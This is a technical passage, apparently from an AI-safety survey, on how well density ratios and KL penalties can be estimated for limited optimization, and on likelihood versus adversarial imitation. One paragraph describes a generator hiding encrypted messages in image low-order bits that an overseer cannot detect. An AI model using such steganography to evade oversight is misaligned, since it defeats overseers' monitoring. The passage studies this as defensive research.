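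A classifier that compares the two policies goes out of date whenever the new policy changes. The developer can instead train one classifier to distinguish base-policy actions from samples of a known density g, such as a Gaussian. Adding log g(a|s) to its score gives an estimate of log π0(a|s), which remains usable as the new policy changes. However, the classifier has to extrapolate if the new policy shifts toward actions that were rare in both training sets.

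### Variational bounds on the KL divergence

The developer can also use the same samples to estimate the KL divergence itself. The Donsker-Varadhan bound holds for any bounded function f:

KL(p ‖ q) ≥ E_p[f(x)] − log E_q[e^(f(x))].

To prove it, let q_f be the distribution proportional to q(x)·e^(f(x)). The left side minus the right side equals KL(p ‖ q_f), which is never negative. The two sides are equal when f is the log-ratio plus any constant. Training a network f to maximize the right side therefore estimates both the divergence and, up to a constant, the log-ratio.

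The f-GAN bound replaces the logarithm with a straight line. Since log t is at most t − 1,

KL(p ‖ q) ≥ E_p[f(x)] − E_q[e^(f(x))] + 1.

Here the best f is exactly the log-ratio, with no free constant. *Gradient-based Bayesian Experimental Design for Implicit Models using Mutual Information Lower Bounds* (2021) traces this bound to earlier work by Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan. For the same f, the bound is never tighter than Donsker-Varadhan, and *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) describes a family of bounds that interpolates between the two. The f-GAN approach also bounds other divergences. For the Jensen-Shannon divergence, it gives the logistic classifier, whose minimum loss is 2 log 2 minus twice that divergence.

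A poorly trained f makes both KL bounds underestimate the divergence, so a safety penalty based on them penalizes the new policy too little for leaving the base policy. Sampling adds more error because a few rare samples can dominate the average of e^f. According to *A Reverse Jensen Inequality Result with Application to Mutual Information Estimation* (2021), the variance of both estimators grows exponentially with the quantity being measured. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) notes that a contrastive alternative, which compares K samples at a time, has low variance but can't produce an estimate above log K.

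### How much divergence N samples can certify

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proved that a similar ceiling applies to every distribution-free lower bound on KL, meaning one that holds with high confidence whatever the two distributions are. With N samples, such a bound can almost never exceed log N, even if the developer knows every probability under the new policy π and has to sample only the base policy π0.

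The proof constructs a second base policy, which imitates π0 with probability 1 − 1/N and π with probability 1/N. It gives every action at least 1/N of its probability under π, so the divergence of π from it is at most log N. With probability (1 − 1/N)^N, which is at least 1/4, N draws from this second policy include no imitations of π and so have the same distribution as draws from π0. A method that certifies a divergence above log N for π0 therefore does so at least a quarter as often for the second policy, where the claim is false. If the method's error rate is at most δ, it can certify a divergence above log N for π0 at most 4δ of the time.

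Ten thousand samples can therefore certify about 9.2 nats, and a million about 13.8. Certifying 20 nats takes about e^20, or 485 million, samples. A language model that diverged from its base policy by an average of 0.1 nats per token would reach 20 nats in a 200-token answer.

The result concerns guarantees, so an estimate above log N may still be accurate. For instance, if both policies really are Gaussian, a few thousand samples are enough to estimate their means and widths, and a formula gives the divergence from those. McAllester and Stratos themselves propose an estimator that has no guarantee for large values.

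A cautious developer would rather have an upper bound, showing that the new policy has not moved far. With continuous actions, no distribution-free method can provide one. A region that π sometimes enters can be shrunk until N draws from π0 would almost certainly miss it. Removing this region from π0 makes the divergence infinite but leaves the samples looking the same, so a valid method always has to allow for an infinite divergence. Best-of-N avoids this problem because its divergence has a known upper bound.

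Developers sometimes also want the log-ratio of two policies averaged over actions from a third, such as an older version whose actions they have stored. *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* (Amalanshu, Squires et al., 2026) gives a lower limit on the width of any distribution-free confidence interval for this average, equal to the sum of the third policy's KL divergences from the other two, minus 2 log N. The limit holds when the third policy is known and the two compared policies are sampled, which can be shown by applying McAllester and Stratos's construction to each of them. However, the paper states it for the case where the two compared policies are known and the third is sampled. It can't be right there, because if the two known policies are nearly identical at every action, their log-ratio is close to zero whatever the third policy does. In the case where the limit holds,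 with N = 10,000 samples from each compared policy and divergences of 15 nats, the interval is at least 11.6 nats wide. At β = 0.1, that leaves the penalty uncertain by more than one unit of reward.

Amalanshu and colleagues also suggest including samples from the third distribution when training the estimator. This reduced average error on most of their benchmarks, which included text, images and a simulated pendulum, but it can't remove the underlying limit.

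### When the policies barely overlap

Even a developer who doesn't need a guarantee can get very poor estimates if the two policies rarely take similar actions, because the classifier can then tell them apart too easily. Suppose the true log-ratio for a typical action of the new policy is 30. A score of 30 gives a loss of about 10^−13, and a score of 10 gives 0.00005. Both are practically zero, so training would barely correct a score of 10. The KL estimate would then be 20 nats too low, which at β = 0.1 makes the penalty 2 units of reward too small.

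Rhodes and colleagues call this the density-chasm problem and typically saw it when the KL divergence exceeded about 20 nats. In one test they used two Gaussians centered at the same point, one a million times narrower than the other. The classifier had the correct mathematical form and one adjustable number, which they set by trying a grid of values. With 10,000 samples the estimate was still far off, and neither the model nor the training procedure could be the cause. The error fell only linearly as the number of samples grew exponentially.

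Their solution is a chain of intermediate distributions. They pair each sample x_0 from p with a sample x_m from q and blend them:

x_k = √(1 − α_k²)·x_0 + α_k·x_m,

where α_k rises from 0 to 1 along the chain. A separate classifier output compares each distribution with the next one, which makes every comparison hard enough to be informative. Adding the estimated log-ratios gives log p − log q, since all the intermediate terms cancel. For the two Gaussians, the chain did better with 100 samples than a single classifier did with 100,000. In another test, with 320-dimensional Gaussians, it was accurate up to about 80 nats, while the single classifier became severely inaccurate above 20. These successes don't contradict the log N limit, because the classifiers were given the right form for Gaussian data and came with no distribution-free guarantee.

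The chain also has weaknesses. Errors from all the links add up, as Chen and colleagues stress, and each comparison is trained on its own part of the chain but has to score every sample. Rhodes and colleagues found no problem from this mismatch in their experiments, but they call for more analysis. In their tests on models of handwritten digits, with one choice of reference distribution, the single classifier's own estimate of the model's negative log-likelihood was 1.33 bits per pixel, while two estimates based on sampling gave 1.45 and 1.48. The smaller gap, 0.12 bits per pixel, is about 65 nats per image. For the chain, the three estimates were within 0.02 bits per pixel of one another, or about 11 nats per image. That agreement may be far too loose for a penalty on individual actions, even if it is good enough for comparing image models.

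Over many steps, even a small difference between policies leads to poor overlap. Suppose the base policy chooses left or right with equal probability at each step and the new policy chooses left 75 percent of the time. The average squared probability ratio under the base policy is 1.25 for one step and 1.25^20, or about 87, for twenty steps. At twenty steps, 10,000 recorded runs of the base policy, reweighted to predict how the new policy will behave, are equivalent to only about 115 fresh runs of the new policy. At fifty steps, they are equivalent to less than one.

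### How quickly the error shrinks

Some assumptions do lead to a guarantee. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, bound the error of a discriminator that estimates the ratio L between two occupancy measures. If L̂ is the estimate, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

average of |L̂ − L| ≤ C·(γ′ + √(log(M/δ)/n))^(1/2).

Here n is the size of the smaller sample, and the average is over the base policy's state-action pairs. A finite set of M functions approximates everything the discriminator can represent, and γ′ reflects how coarse the approximation is. When γ′ is negligible, the bound shrinks as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data, such as 160,000 samples instead of 10,000.

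The fourth root comes from taking two square roots. In the proof, the discriminator's loss approaches its minimum at a rate of n^(−1/2). The loss curve is flat near its minimum, so a small excess loss g allows an error of about √g in the ratio, which gives n^(−1/4). Other methods and assumptions can give better rates. *Hellinger Decision Trees for Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) uses a different loss and obtains a faster rate for the part of the error that comes from limited data.

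The constant C is a bigger problem than the rate. If the true ratio always lies between 0.1 and 10, the bound from Liu and colleagues' formula stays above 1 until n exceeds roughly 20 trillion. The ratio averages exactly 1 under the base policy, so a bound that large is useless in practice. The theorem also assumes that training finds the discriminator with the lowest loss on the samples, and Liu and colleagues say an earlier implementation did not find it.

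Averaging over the base policy also hides errors on rare actions. If an action has a base probability of one in a million, an error of 1,000 in its ratio adds only 0.001 to the average. The theorem also requires the ratio to stay between two positive constants, which rules out actions that the base policy never takes. Liu and colleagues suggest that clipping the ratio can enforce this condition. But if the ratio in a KL penalty were clipped at 10, the penalty for any action would be at most β·log 10, or 0.23 at β = 0.1, however unlikely the action is under the base policy. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) proves nearly optimal rates for some unbounded ratios, but the target distribution still has to lie where the other distribution can produce samples.

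### A harmful action that never appears

Suppose a developer draws 10,000 actions from the base policy, checks them all, and finds no instance of a certain harmful action. If the policy takes that action with probability p, the chance of finding no instances is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls below 5 percent once p exceeds 0.0003. The developer can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the action's probability is below about 3 in 10,000.

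A 0.01-quantilizer can make an action up to 100 times as likely as it is under the base policy, so the developer can only guarantee that the harmful action's probability is below 3 in 100 after quantilizing. It would get that high only if the action is as common under the base policy as the test allows and the utility function ranks it near the top. A flawed utility function might rank it there, and the test does not measure utility. To guarantee a probability below one in a million with the same quantilizer, the base probability has to be below one in 100 million, which takes about 300 million draws with no harmful ones. The draws also have to come from the kinds of situations in which the agent will act.

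In KL-regularized optimization with values between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, an action can become at most about 22,000 times more likely. Multiplying this by 0.0003 gives more than 1, so the test provides no protection.

A classifier can't supply the missing information. If the harmful action appears only among the new policy's samples, a flexible network can keep reducing its loss by raising the action's score without limit, so the final score depends on the network and on when training stops. Chen and colleagues warn against treating missing overlap as thin overlap. Clipping extreme ratios stabilizes the calculation but doesn't show how likely the action was under the base policy.

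### Latent-variable imitators

Some samplers have a known internal structure that allows better estimates. A latent-variable imitator first draws a hidden variable z, which might represent going left or right around an obstacle, and then draws an action given z. Both steps have explicit probabilities, but the probability of the action alone is a sum or integral over every possible z:

π0(a|s) = ∫ π0(z|s)·π0(a|s,z) dz.

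To avoid computing the integral, a variational autoencoder trains a second network, the encoder, to guess which z led to a given action. If r(z|s,a) is its guess, the evidence lower bound (ELBO) is

ELBO = E_r[log π0(z|s) + log π0(a|s,z) − log r(z|s,a)],

and log π0(a|s) equals the ELBO plus the KL divergence of the encoder's guess from the true distribution of z given the action. The divergence is never negative, so the ELBO never exceeds the true log-probability.

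For example, suppose the imitator goes left or right with equal probability, and takes a certain steering action with probability 0.19 when it goes left and 0.01 when it goes right. The action's overall probability is 0.10, which has a natural logarithm of −2.30. An encoder that always assigns 50 percent to each direction gives an ELBO of −3.13. If the encoder instead assigns left its correct probability given this action, 95 percent, the ELBO equals the action's log-probability of −2.30.

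Importance sampling reduces the gap by drawing several values of z from the encoder and averaging π0(z|s)·π0(a|s,z)/r(z|s,a) over them. This average is an unbiased estimate of π0(a|s), but its logarithm is too low on average because the logarithm is concave. The expected logarithm equals the ELBO with one draw, rises to −2.72 with two draws from the poor encoder, and approaches the true value as the number of draws grows. A single estimate can still be too high, but the chance that it is at least 20 times the true probability is at most 5 percent.

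When the developer knows log π exactly and uses the ELBO in place of log π0, the estimated log-ratio is too high, so the penalty on the new policy is too large. This error is on the cautious side, because if the estimated KL divergence stays within a limit, the true one does too. But the size of the error varies between actions, so the penalty favors actions for which the encoder approximates the posterior well.

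Importance sampling has the opposite effect for an energy-based imitator. The developer uses it to estimate the normalizing constant Z(s), and the resulting estimate of log Z(s) is too low on average. Because log π0(a|s) is −E(s,a) − log Z(s), the estimate of log π0(a|s) is too high on average, which makes the penalty too small.

If the new policy is also a latent-variable model, the developer may have an ELBO for each policy, but the difference between the two ELBOs can be above or below the true log-ratio. Suppose the true log-ratio is 2 nats. If the bound is 1.5 nats too low for the new policy and 0.5 too low for the base policy, the estimate is 1. If the errors are swapped, it is 3. McAllester and Stratos note that their own estimator, which subtracts one upper bound from another, is likewise not guaranteed to be an upper or a lower bound. The penalty could be too small if fine-tuning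 changes the new policy faster than its encoder can adapt.

A cautious estimate is still possible if both models use the same kind of hidden variable. Each time the new policy acts, the developer records z along with the action and computes

log π(z|s) + log π(a|s,z) − log π0(z|s) − log π0(a|s,z).

The average of this quantity is the KL divergence between the two models' joint distributions of z and a, which is never smaller than the divergence between their actions alone. Estimating it requires no encoder. The estimate can be far too high if z has different meanings in the two models. For example, two models with identical actions would appear to diverge if one had swapped the hidden codes for left and right. Fine-tuning usually starts from a copy of the base policy, so the codes at least begin with the same meanings. The same kind of bound works for diffusion policies, with the sequence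 of partly denoised actions as the hidden variable.

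## Likelihood training compared with adversarial and energy-based training

The guarantees so far all compare the optimized policy with the base policy, so they protect people only if the base policy rarely takes actions the demonstrators would avoid. Even if a developer can compute an imitation model's action probabilities exactly, those probabilities may differ from the demonstrators', in ways that depend partly on how the developer trained the model.

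### The argument for scoring by probability

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues asked how to train a system to answer questions as a particular person would, with some guarantee that its answers will eventually be good. One option was to train it like a GAN, with a discriminator trained to distinguish the system's answers from the person's. The discriminator's ability then limits what the system learns. If the discriminator can judge grammar but not content, the system will learn to write grammatical answers, whether or not they are correct.

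Even a very capable discriminator can miss some differences. For example, a system that generates cat pictures could hide an encrypted message in the lowest-order bits of the image, which should be random. An overseer with only the recipient's public key couldn't tell pictures with messages from pictures without them, even if it were more intelligent than the generator.

Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* compares adversarial training with retrodiction. In retrodiction, the imitator outputs a probability distribution over answers, and its score is the log-probability it gave to the person's actual answer. Behavioral cloning by maximum likelihood uses the same score.

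Likelihood training penalizes hidden messages even if the scorer can't recognize them. Suppose each picture has 1,000 random low-order bits, and an imitator always fills them with an encrypted 500-bit message. With a fixed key, it can produce at most 2^500 of the 2^1000 possible patterns. A person's picture will almost never match one of these, and when it doesn't, the imitator gives it a probability of zero and gets a score of minus infinity. An imitator that hides no message gives every pattern the same probability and loses only the unavoidable 693 nats.

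One of the two disadvantages listed on the Arbital page is that an efficient way to imitate a person is not guaranteed to give an efficient way to compute probabilities. For example, if people answer a question by multiplying two large primes, an imitator can easily do the same. But to show that a particular answer was likely, it has to determine whether the number is such a product, which may require factoring it. Taylor and colleagues make a similar point about variational autoencoders, which can efficiently imitate only "reversible" algorithms, roughly those whose hidden choices can be worked out from their output.

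The other disadvantage is that a developer can't tell from a log-probability score alone whether an imitator is bad in absolute terms. A discriminator can check a Sudoku solution and detect an imitator that can't solve the puzzle. On a Sudoku with 50 empty cells, an imitator that guesses every digit at random scores −110 nats, while a perfect one scores zero. But for a paragraph of free writing, −110 nats might be the best possible score. To interpret the number, the developer needs to know how predictable the person is.

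Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* suggests making the person easier to imitate. The person still has to complete the task, but tries to do it in a way that the discriminator mistakes for the AI's, while the AI tries to pass for the person. This can work only if both can do the task in ways the discriminator can't tell apart. It fails, for example, if the person can move only by walking and the AI only by crawling. The resulting base policy also copies what people do when they are trying to be easy to imitate, which may differ from their usual behavior.

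### Which errors matter to a quantilizer

The log-probability score heavily penalizes an imitator for giving too little probability to what people do, but barely penalizes it for adding things they never do. For example, an imitator that hides messages in one picture out of ten still gives every real picture at least 90 percent of the probability that the same imitator would without the hidden messages. Its score falls by at most log(1/0.9), or about 0.11 nats.

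In a smaller example, people choose X and Y half the time each and never choose Z. Imitator 1 chooses X, Y and Z with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and imitator 2 chooses them with probabilities 0.99, 0.01 and 0.

| Measure | Imitator 1 | Imitator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, KL(people ‖ imitator) | 0.11 | 1.61 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Reverse KL, KL(imitator ‖ people) | infinite | 0.64 |
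| Chance that a 0.1-quantilizer returns Z, if Z scores highest | 100% | 0% |

Maximum likelihood minimizes the forward KL, which averages the log-ratio over people's actions. People never take Z, so it doesn't affect that average, and imitator 1 scores much better. Imitator 1 also scores better on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which the original GAN objective minimizes when the discriminator is optimal. The reverse KL averages over the imitator's actions, so any probability on Z makes it infinite, and imitator 2 scores better.

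If the utility function ranks Z highest, Z fills the whole top tenth of imitator 1's distribution, and a 0.1-quantilizer always returns it. Suppose Z has a hidden cost of 100 and the other actions cost nothing. The expected cost is then 0 for people, 10 for imitator 1 and 100 for the quantilizer. Correctly computing Z's probability as 0.10 doesn't prevent this. The quantilizer's guarantee still holds, because it only limits expected cost to ten times the imitator's.

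Imitator 2's mistake reduces performance instead. If Y is the best action, quantilizing people's real choices with q = 0.1 would always return Y. Quantilizing imitator 2 returns Y only 10 percent of the time, because the quantilizer can't make Y more than ten times as likely as the imitator does.

Likelihood training only weakly limits the dangerous kind of error. If the forward KL is κ, the imitator can give at most 1 − e^(−κ) of its probability to actions people never take, and imitator 1 reaches this limit. Quantilizing multiplies the limit by up to 1/q. Keeping such actions below 1 percent with q = 0.1 therefore requires a forward KL of about 0.001 nats per decision. The developer can't determine κ from the training score, because the score also includes the person's own unpredictability, as in the Sudoku example.

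Minimizing the reverse KL is not enough either. If people do choose Z, but only once in a million times, an imitator with probabilities 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 has a reverse KL of only 0.08, much lower than imitator 2's. Yet a 0.1-quantilizer built on it could return Z 10 percent of the time. A quantilizer needs a cap on how far the imitator overstates the probability of *each* harmful action, and none of the three objectives provides one.

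A discriminator could remove imitator 1's mistake. People never choose Z, so an ideal discriminator classifies every Z as the imitator's, and discarding those answers leaves X and Y with probability one half each. This fails if the discriminator can't distinguish Z from X, as with the hidden messages.

### The same image generator trained both ways

*A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) argues that adversarial training may be worthwhile even for a model with computable probabilities. If a model is too simple to represent everything in the data, maximum likelihood makes it cover all the clusters of good examples, and much of its probability ends up in the gaps between them. For a robot that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, a gap might be the path straight into the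 obstacle. An adversarially trained model should fill as many clusters as it can while avoiding the gaps.

This follows from their version of the generator's loss, which is the average of log(1 − D) − log D over generated samples, where D is the discriminator's probability that a sample is real. For an ideal discriminator, this average equals the reverse KL. Adversarial training can therefore favor either imitator in the example, depending on the loss.

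In 2017, two groups tested adversarial training on normalizing flows, which are generators with exact densities. Both used Wasserstein GAN training, which tries to minimize how far probability has to move to turn the generated distribution into the real one. In *Flow-GAN*, Grover, Dhar and Ermon (2017) trained the same generator by maximum likelihood, adversarially, and with a weighted sum of the two objectives, using handwritten digits (MNIST) and small color photographs (CIFAR-10). They reported negative log-likelihood on test images, where lower is better, and a sample-quality score, where higher is better.

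| Training | Digits: negative log-likelihood, nats | Digits: sample quality | Photos: negative log-likelihood, bits per dimension | Photos: sample quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | −3,335 | 7.42 | 3.54 | 2.92 |
| Adversarial | −1,604 | 9.24 | 8.53 | 5.76 |
| Both | −3,343 | 9.37 | 4.21 | 3.90 |

On photographs, the adversarially trained flow produced the best-scoring samples but predicted real images worse than a model that treats every possible image as equally likely, which needs 8 bits per dimension. Its likelihoods mostly got worse during training. The combined objective did best on both measures for digits and fell between the other two objectives for photographs. The sample scores deserve some caution, because a simple mixture of Gaussians, with one centered on each training image, beat the adversarial model on both measures when the width of the Gaussians was well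 chosen.

*Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs* (Danihelka, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, 2017) reports results for flows trained on 32 × 32 images of celebrity faces. The likelihood-trained flow's negative log-density averaged 4.27 bits per dimension on unseen real faces and 4.35 on its own samples. The adversarial flow's averaged more than 8 on real faces and −1.12 on its own samples. (A negative value is possible because a density can exceed one.) All 19,867 validation images had low densities under the adversarial flow, so a few odd images can't explain the average. The flow had put nearly all its probability in a region with almost no volume, and the real faces lay outside it. Training with the Jensen-Shannon objective gave the same result.

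This would ruin a KL penalty. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the log-likelihood gap between a real face and one of the flow's samples is more than 19,000 nats. At β = 0.1, the penalty for producing a real face would be over 1,900 units of reward larger than for producing one of those samples. Best-of-N on the same flow doesn't use log-likelihoods. It would return one of the flow's samples, which looked more coherent than those of the likelihood-trained flow.

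Ordinary GANs have no density to compare. *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models* (Wu, Burda and colleagues, 2016) gives them one by adding a little Gaussian noise to each output, then estimates the probability of a test image with annealed importance sampling. This method starts from a random latent input and moves it in small steps toward inputs that would generate the image. It multiplies together a probability ratio from each step to get the estimate.

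On images of digits, a variational autoencoder reached a log-likelihood of 991 nats and a GAN with the same generator architecture reached 627, where higher is better. The GAN had nearly the same likelihood on its training images as on new ones, so it hadn't simply memorized them. But it had missed parts of the data. Among 100 samples, 37 were 1s and only one was a 2. This imbalance explains little of the gap, since making a digit ten times too rare lowers the log-likelihood of its images by at most 2.3 nats. It matters more for a quantilizer. If people write 2s 10 percent of the time and the imitator writes them 1 percent of the time, a 0.1-quantilizer can at best bring them back to 10 percent.

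Kernel density estimation, the usual alternative that takes less compute, places a small Gaussian around each of many samples and averages them. With a million samples, it estimated 351 nats for the autoencoder and 300 for the GAN, hiding most of the difference between them. Grover and colleagues checked the method against exact values and found that it ranked the models wrongly on photographs.

Annealed importance sampling is far more accurate but too slow for a KL penalty, which needs a new estimate for every action in training. Wu and colleagues used 1.6 million moves per image (16 chains, each with 10,000 intermediate distributions and ten small moves at each distribution). As *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs* (2024) notes, the estimate is still only a lower bound on average, which tightens as the number of intermediate distributions grows. The estimate also describes the GAN with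 noise added, and Danihelka and colleagues warn that assuming a fixed amount of noise would hide the near-zero volume they found.

### Text models with exact probabilities

Adversarially trained text models generate one token at a time, so they have exact probabilities like any language model. Many researchers hoped they would produce better text than likelihood-trained models, which are trained only on human text but have to continue their own text when generating.

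Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, showed that earlier comparisons had mostly measured quality and ignored diversity. In one standard test, a fixed random network generates the training data, so the experimenter can compute how probable each model's output is under that network. Four published GANs scored between 6.91 and 8.74, where lower is better, and a likelihood-trained model scored 9.40. Lowering that model's sampling temperature to 0.4, which makes likely tokens even likelier, improved its score to 5.50. The test is misleading because a temperature near zero improved the score further, to 4.58, even though the model then repeated a single sequence.

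They therefore compared the models at many temperatures, measuring both quality and diversity. They searched 300 configurations of their own GAN but only 50 of the likelihood-trained model. On news text, the likelihood-trained model gave a better trade-off than every GAN they tested. The best GANs were trained on likelihood for a long time and then adversarially with a very small learning rate, so they barely changed after the likelihood training. As soon as adversarial updates began, the generated text became much less varied and the models assigned lower probability to held-out human text.

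Lowering the temperature is a form of limited optimization, a topic *Language GANs Falling Short* doesn't discuss. Sampling a token at temperature α gives probabilities proportional to π0^(1/α). This is exactly the KL-regularized optimum when the reward is log π0 and β = α/(1 − α), so a temperature of 0.4 corresponds to a β of about 0.67. In this test, a model that covered everything and was then mildly optimized did better than one trained adversarially.

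The same step helps imitator 1. At a temperature of 0.4, the probability of Z falls from 0.10 to about 0.012, while X and Y remain equally likely. A 0.1-quantilizer would then return Z 12 percent of the time instead of always. Caccia and colleagues also tried discarding whole sentences whose probability fell below a threshold. This seemed slightly better than changing the temperature, but became exponentially slower as the threshold rose. Filtering by a discriminator's score gave them no additional insight. Filtering by probability needs a computable density, and it helps only when the imitator's mistakes are rarer than its good actions. It also removes good actions that people rarely take.

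Later work narrowed the gap. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) presented ScratchGAN, an adversarial model that skips the initial likelihood training. It did slightly better than a likelihood-trained model on a measure of overall consistency, but the likelihood-trained model's text appeared more diverse on another measure. All of these models are tiny by current standards, so the experiments don't show how adversarial training would compare at today's scale.

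### Recovering an energy from the discriminator

A discriminator normally learns the ratio between the demonstrators' density and the generator's. Finn and colleagues pointed out that if the generator's density is known, the developer can supply it, so the discriminator only has to learn the demonstrators' density. They write that density as exp(−c)/Z, where c is a learned energy for a whole trajectory. The only change to an ordinary classifier is to subtract the generator's log-density from the input to the final sigmoid. The classifier's constant term then estimates log Z, so training yields a normalized density.

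Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made this practical by judging single actions, since classifiers trained on whole courses of behavior overfitted. Their method, AIRL, uses the discriminator

D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / (exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s)),

where π is the current policy and f is a learned function. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s,a) − log π(a|s). When the policy matches the expert, D is one half everywhere, so f(s,a) equals the log-probability of the expert's action. GAIL's discriminator also ends at one half everywhere, but without the known density inside it, nothing about the expert can be read from it.

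In principle, then, f can replace log π0 in a KL penalty, with no unknown Z(s). But until the policy matches the expert, the two visit states at different rates, and f also includes the log-ratio of those rates. The same is true of any classifier that compares policies acting on their own. Over many steps, this extra term distorts choices in the same way as a missing Z(s).

Fu and colleagues tested AIRL with 50 demonstrations from simulated experts. On a four-legged robot, it scored 1,239, compared with 1,359 for GAIL and 1,538 for the expert. On a running robot, it scored 1,840, compared with 1,643 for GAIL and 1,811 for the expert. They considered the overall difference between AIRL and GAIL negligible. These scores measure the policies' performance, so they don't show how accurate f is as a log-probability, especially for rare actions.

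Fu and colleagues mainly wanted a reward that still works when the environment changes, and a function that records the expert's action probabilities is poorly suited to that. In one test, they moved a maze's wall after training. Policies trained on such a function kept heading along the old path, which the wall now blocked, while policies trained on a reward that depended only on position found the new path. A KL penalty toward the expert's old behavior would have the same weakness, because that behavior doesn't show what the expert would do after the wall moved.

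*Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) argues that AIRL isn't really adversarial. A GAN holds the discriminator fixed while it updates the generator, but AIRL lets the log π(a|s) inside the discriminator change with the policy. This update matches no known adversarial objective, and the paper derives AIRL from a non-adversarial objective.

Alternating between the two networks still helps correct errors in f. If f is wrongly high for some action that neither the expert nor the policy has taken, the policy is likely to move toward that action, and the discriminator can then correct f. This correction stops when training ends, but an optimizer with a new reward may search places that the AIRL policy never explored.

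### How an entropy bonus changes action probabilities

GAIL can also distort probabilities, because its objective includes a bonus for randomness. As *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) writes it, GAIL minimizes

JS(ρπ, ρE) − λ·H(π),

where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the policy's and the expert's occupancy measures, H(π) is the policy's entropy (the average of −log π(a|s)), and λ sets the size of the bonus. Ho and Ermon give a reason not to demand an exact match. With a limited number of demonstrations, it would forbid every state-action pair that the expert happened not to show.

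Suppose the expert always takes the same action at a single decision, and λ = 0.1. If there is one other action, the policy that minimizes the objective takes it 2.8 percent of the time. If there are ten others, it takes one of them 16 percent of the time, and a 0.1-quantilizer that ranked those ten highest would never take the expert's action. At λ = 0.01, the total probability of the ten actions is only about 10^−14. The policy's probabilities for unusual actions can therefore depend almost entirely on λ and the number of available actions, rather than on the demonstrations.

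### Implicit behavioral cloning

Energy-based imitators can also learn without a second policy. Florence, Lynch and colleagues (2021), in *Implicit Behavioral Cloning*, trained a network to give low energy to demonstrated actions. "Implicit" here means that the robot finds its action by searching for the lowest energy. For each demonstrated action a, training draws a number of counter-examples a1, a2 and so on within preset limits, and minimizes

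−log [ exp(−E(s,a)) / (exp(−E(s,a)) + Σj exp(−E(s,aj))) ].

The denominator stands in for Z(s), which itself remains arbitrary because the loss only compares actions within a state.

The energy-based model was compared with a network that predicts one action by minimizing squared error and with a mixture-density network, which has an explicit density. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to push a block to a target after training on 2,000 demonstrations. All three models succeeded at least 98 percent of the time when given the block's position directly. When given camera images instead, the energy-based model succeeded 100 percent of the time, the squared-error model 87 percent and the mixture model 10 percent. In another task, where the correct action changes abruptly, the energy-based model kept a 95 percent success rate with up to 16 action dimensions, while the squared-error model did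 so with up to eight. Near such abrupt changes, a squared-error model tends to output intermediate actions that no demonstrator took.

On seven benchmark tasks with human demonstrations, the energy-based model beat the squared-error model on four and lost on three. Florence and colleagues then trained both models on only the better half of the demonstrations, which improved the energy-based model on five of the seven tasks and the squared-error model on two. This filtering resembles a 0.5-quantilizer applied to whole demonstrations, although a new model fitted to the filtered data no longer guarantees the quantilizer's exact cap on probabilities.

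These tests don't show that the energies would make a good base policy. A robot that always takes the lowest-energy action follows a deterministic policy, and Carey's result rules out a guarantee for such a policy when actions are continuous. Quantilizing requires sampling actions at random in proportion to exp(−E), and success rates for the lowest-energy action give little evidence about whether those samples match people's choices.

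Another weakness is that the counter-examples cover high-dimensional action spaces sparsely. One of the robot tasks used two arms with a combined 12 action dimensions. A region that covers a tenth of the range in each dimension fills 10^−12 of the space, so a billion counter-examples drawn uniformly at random would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting it even once. If the network assigns low energy to that region, training is unlikely to correct it.

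Langevin sampling, which Florence and colleagues used in one variant, helps because it can find some of these regions by moving candidate actions toward lower energy while adding noise. But Finn and colleagues had already warned that an energy model may wrongly keep low energy in regions its sampler doesn't reach. A more thorough sampler, used later to draw actions for a quantilizer, could find those regions.

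### Adversarial and energy-based imitation in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use AIRL to learn rewards. *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it for industrial control because the partition function Z is intractable when states and actions are continuous. *Integrating AIRL-Based Reward Estimation into a Control Method Using Fuzzy Inference* (2026) uses it to supply the reward for a fuzzy-logic controller.

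Energy-based policies have become faster. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* introduces EnergyFlow, a flow-matching policy built around an explicit energy function. It produced actions about as quickly as an ordinary flow policy and succeeded more often than implicit behavioral cloning, which needed computationally intensive Langevin sampling to perform well. This removes much of the practical disadvantage of using an energy function, but a developer who wants normalized probabilities still needs Z(s).

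The proposal most relevant to limited optimization combines adversarial imitation with cloning. Zhou and colleagues replace GAIL's entropy bonus with a KL penalty toward a reference policy, which can be a clone. The entropy bonus is the special case in which the reference policy gives all actions equal probability. With a cloned reference, unusual actions start from the clone's low probabilities, and having more of them available doesn't by itself make the policy choose them more often.

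Zhou and colleagues also penalize large learned rewards. They prove that with N demonstrations and K practice episodes, the error in their regularized objective shrinks roughly as 1/K + 1/N. Earlier general bounds for adversarial imitation shrink only as the square root of those terms, so halving the error could take four times as much data instead of twice as much. The comparison is loose because the earlier results bound the unregularized performance gap between expert and learner. Maximum-likelihood cloning achieves a 1/N rate on that gap without any practice episodes if the expert is deterministic, but its general guarantee for experts who vary their actions is also a square-root rate.

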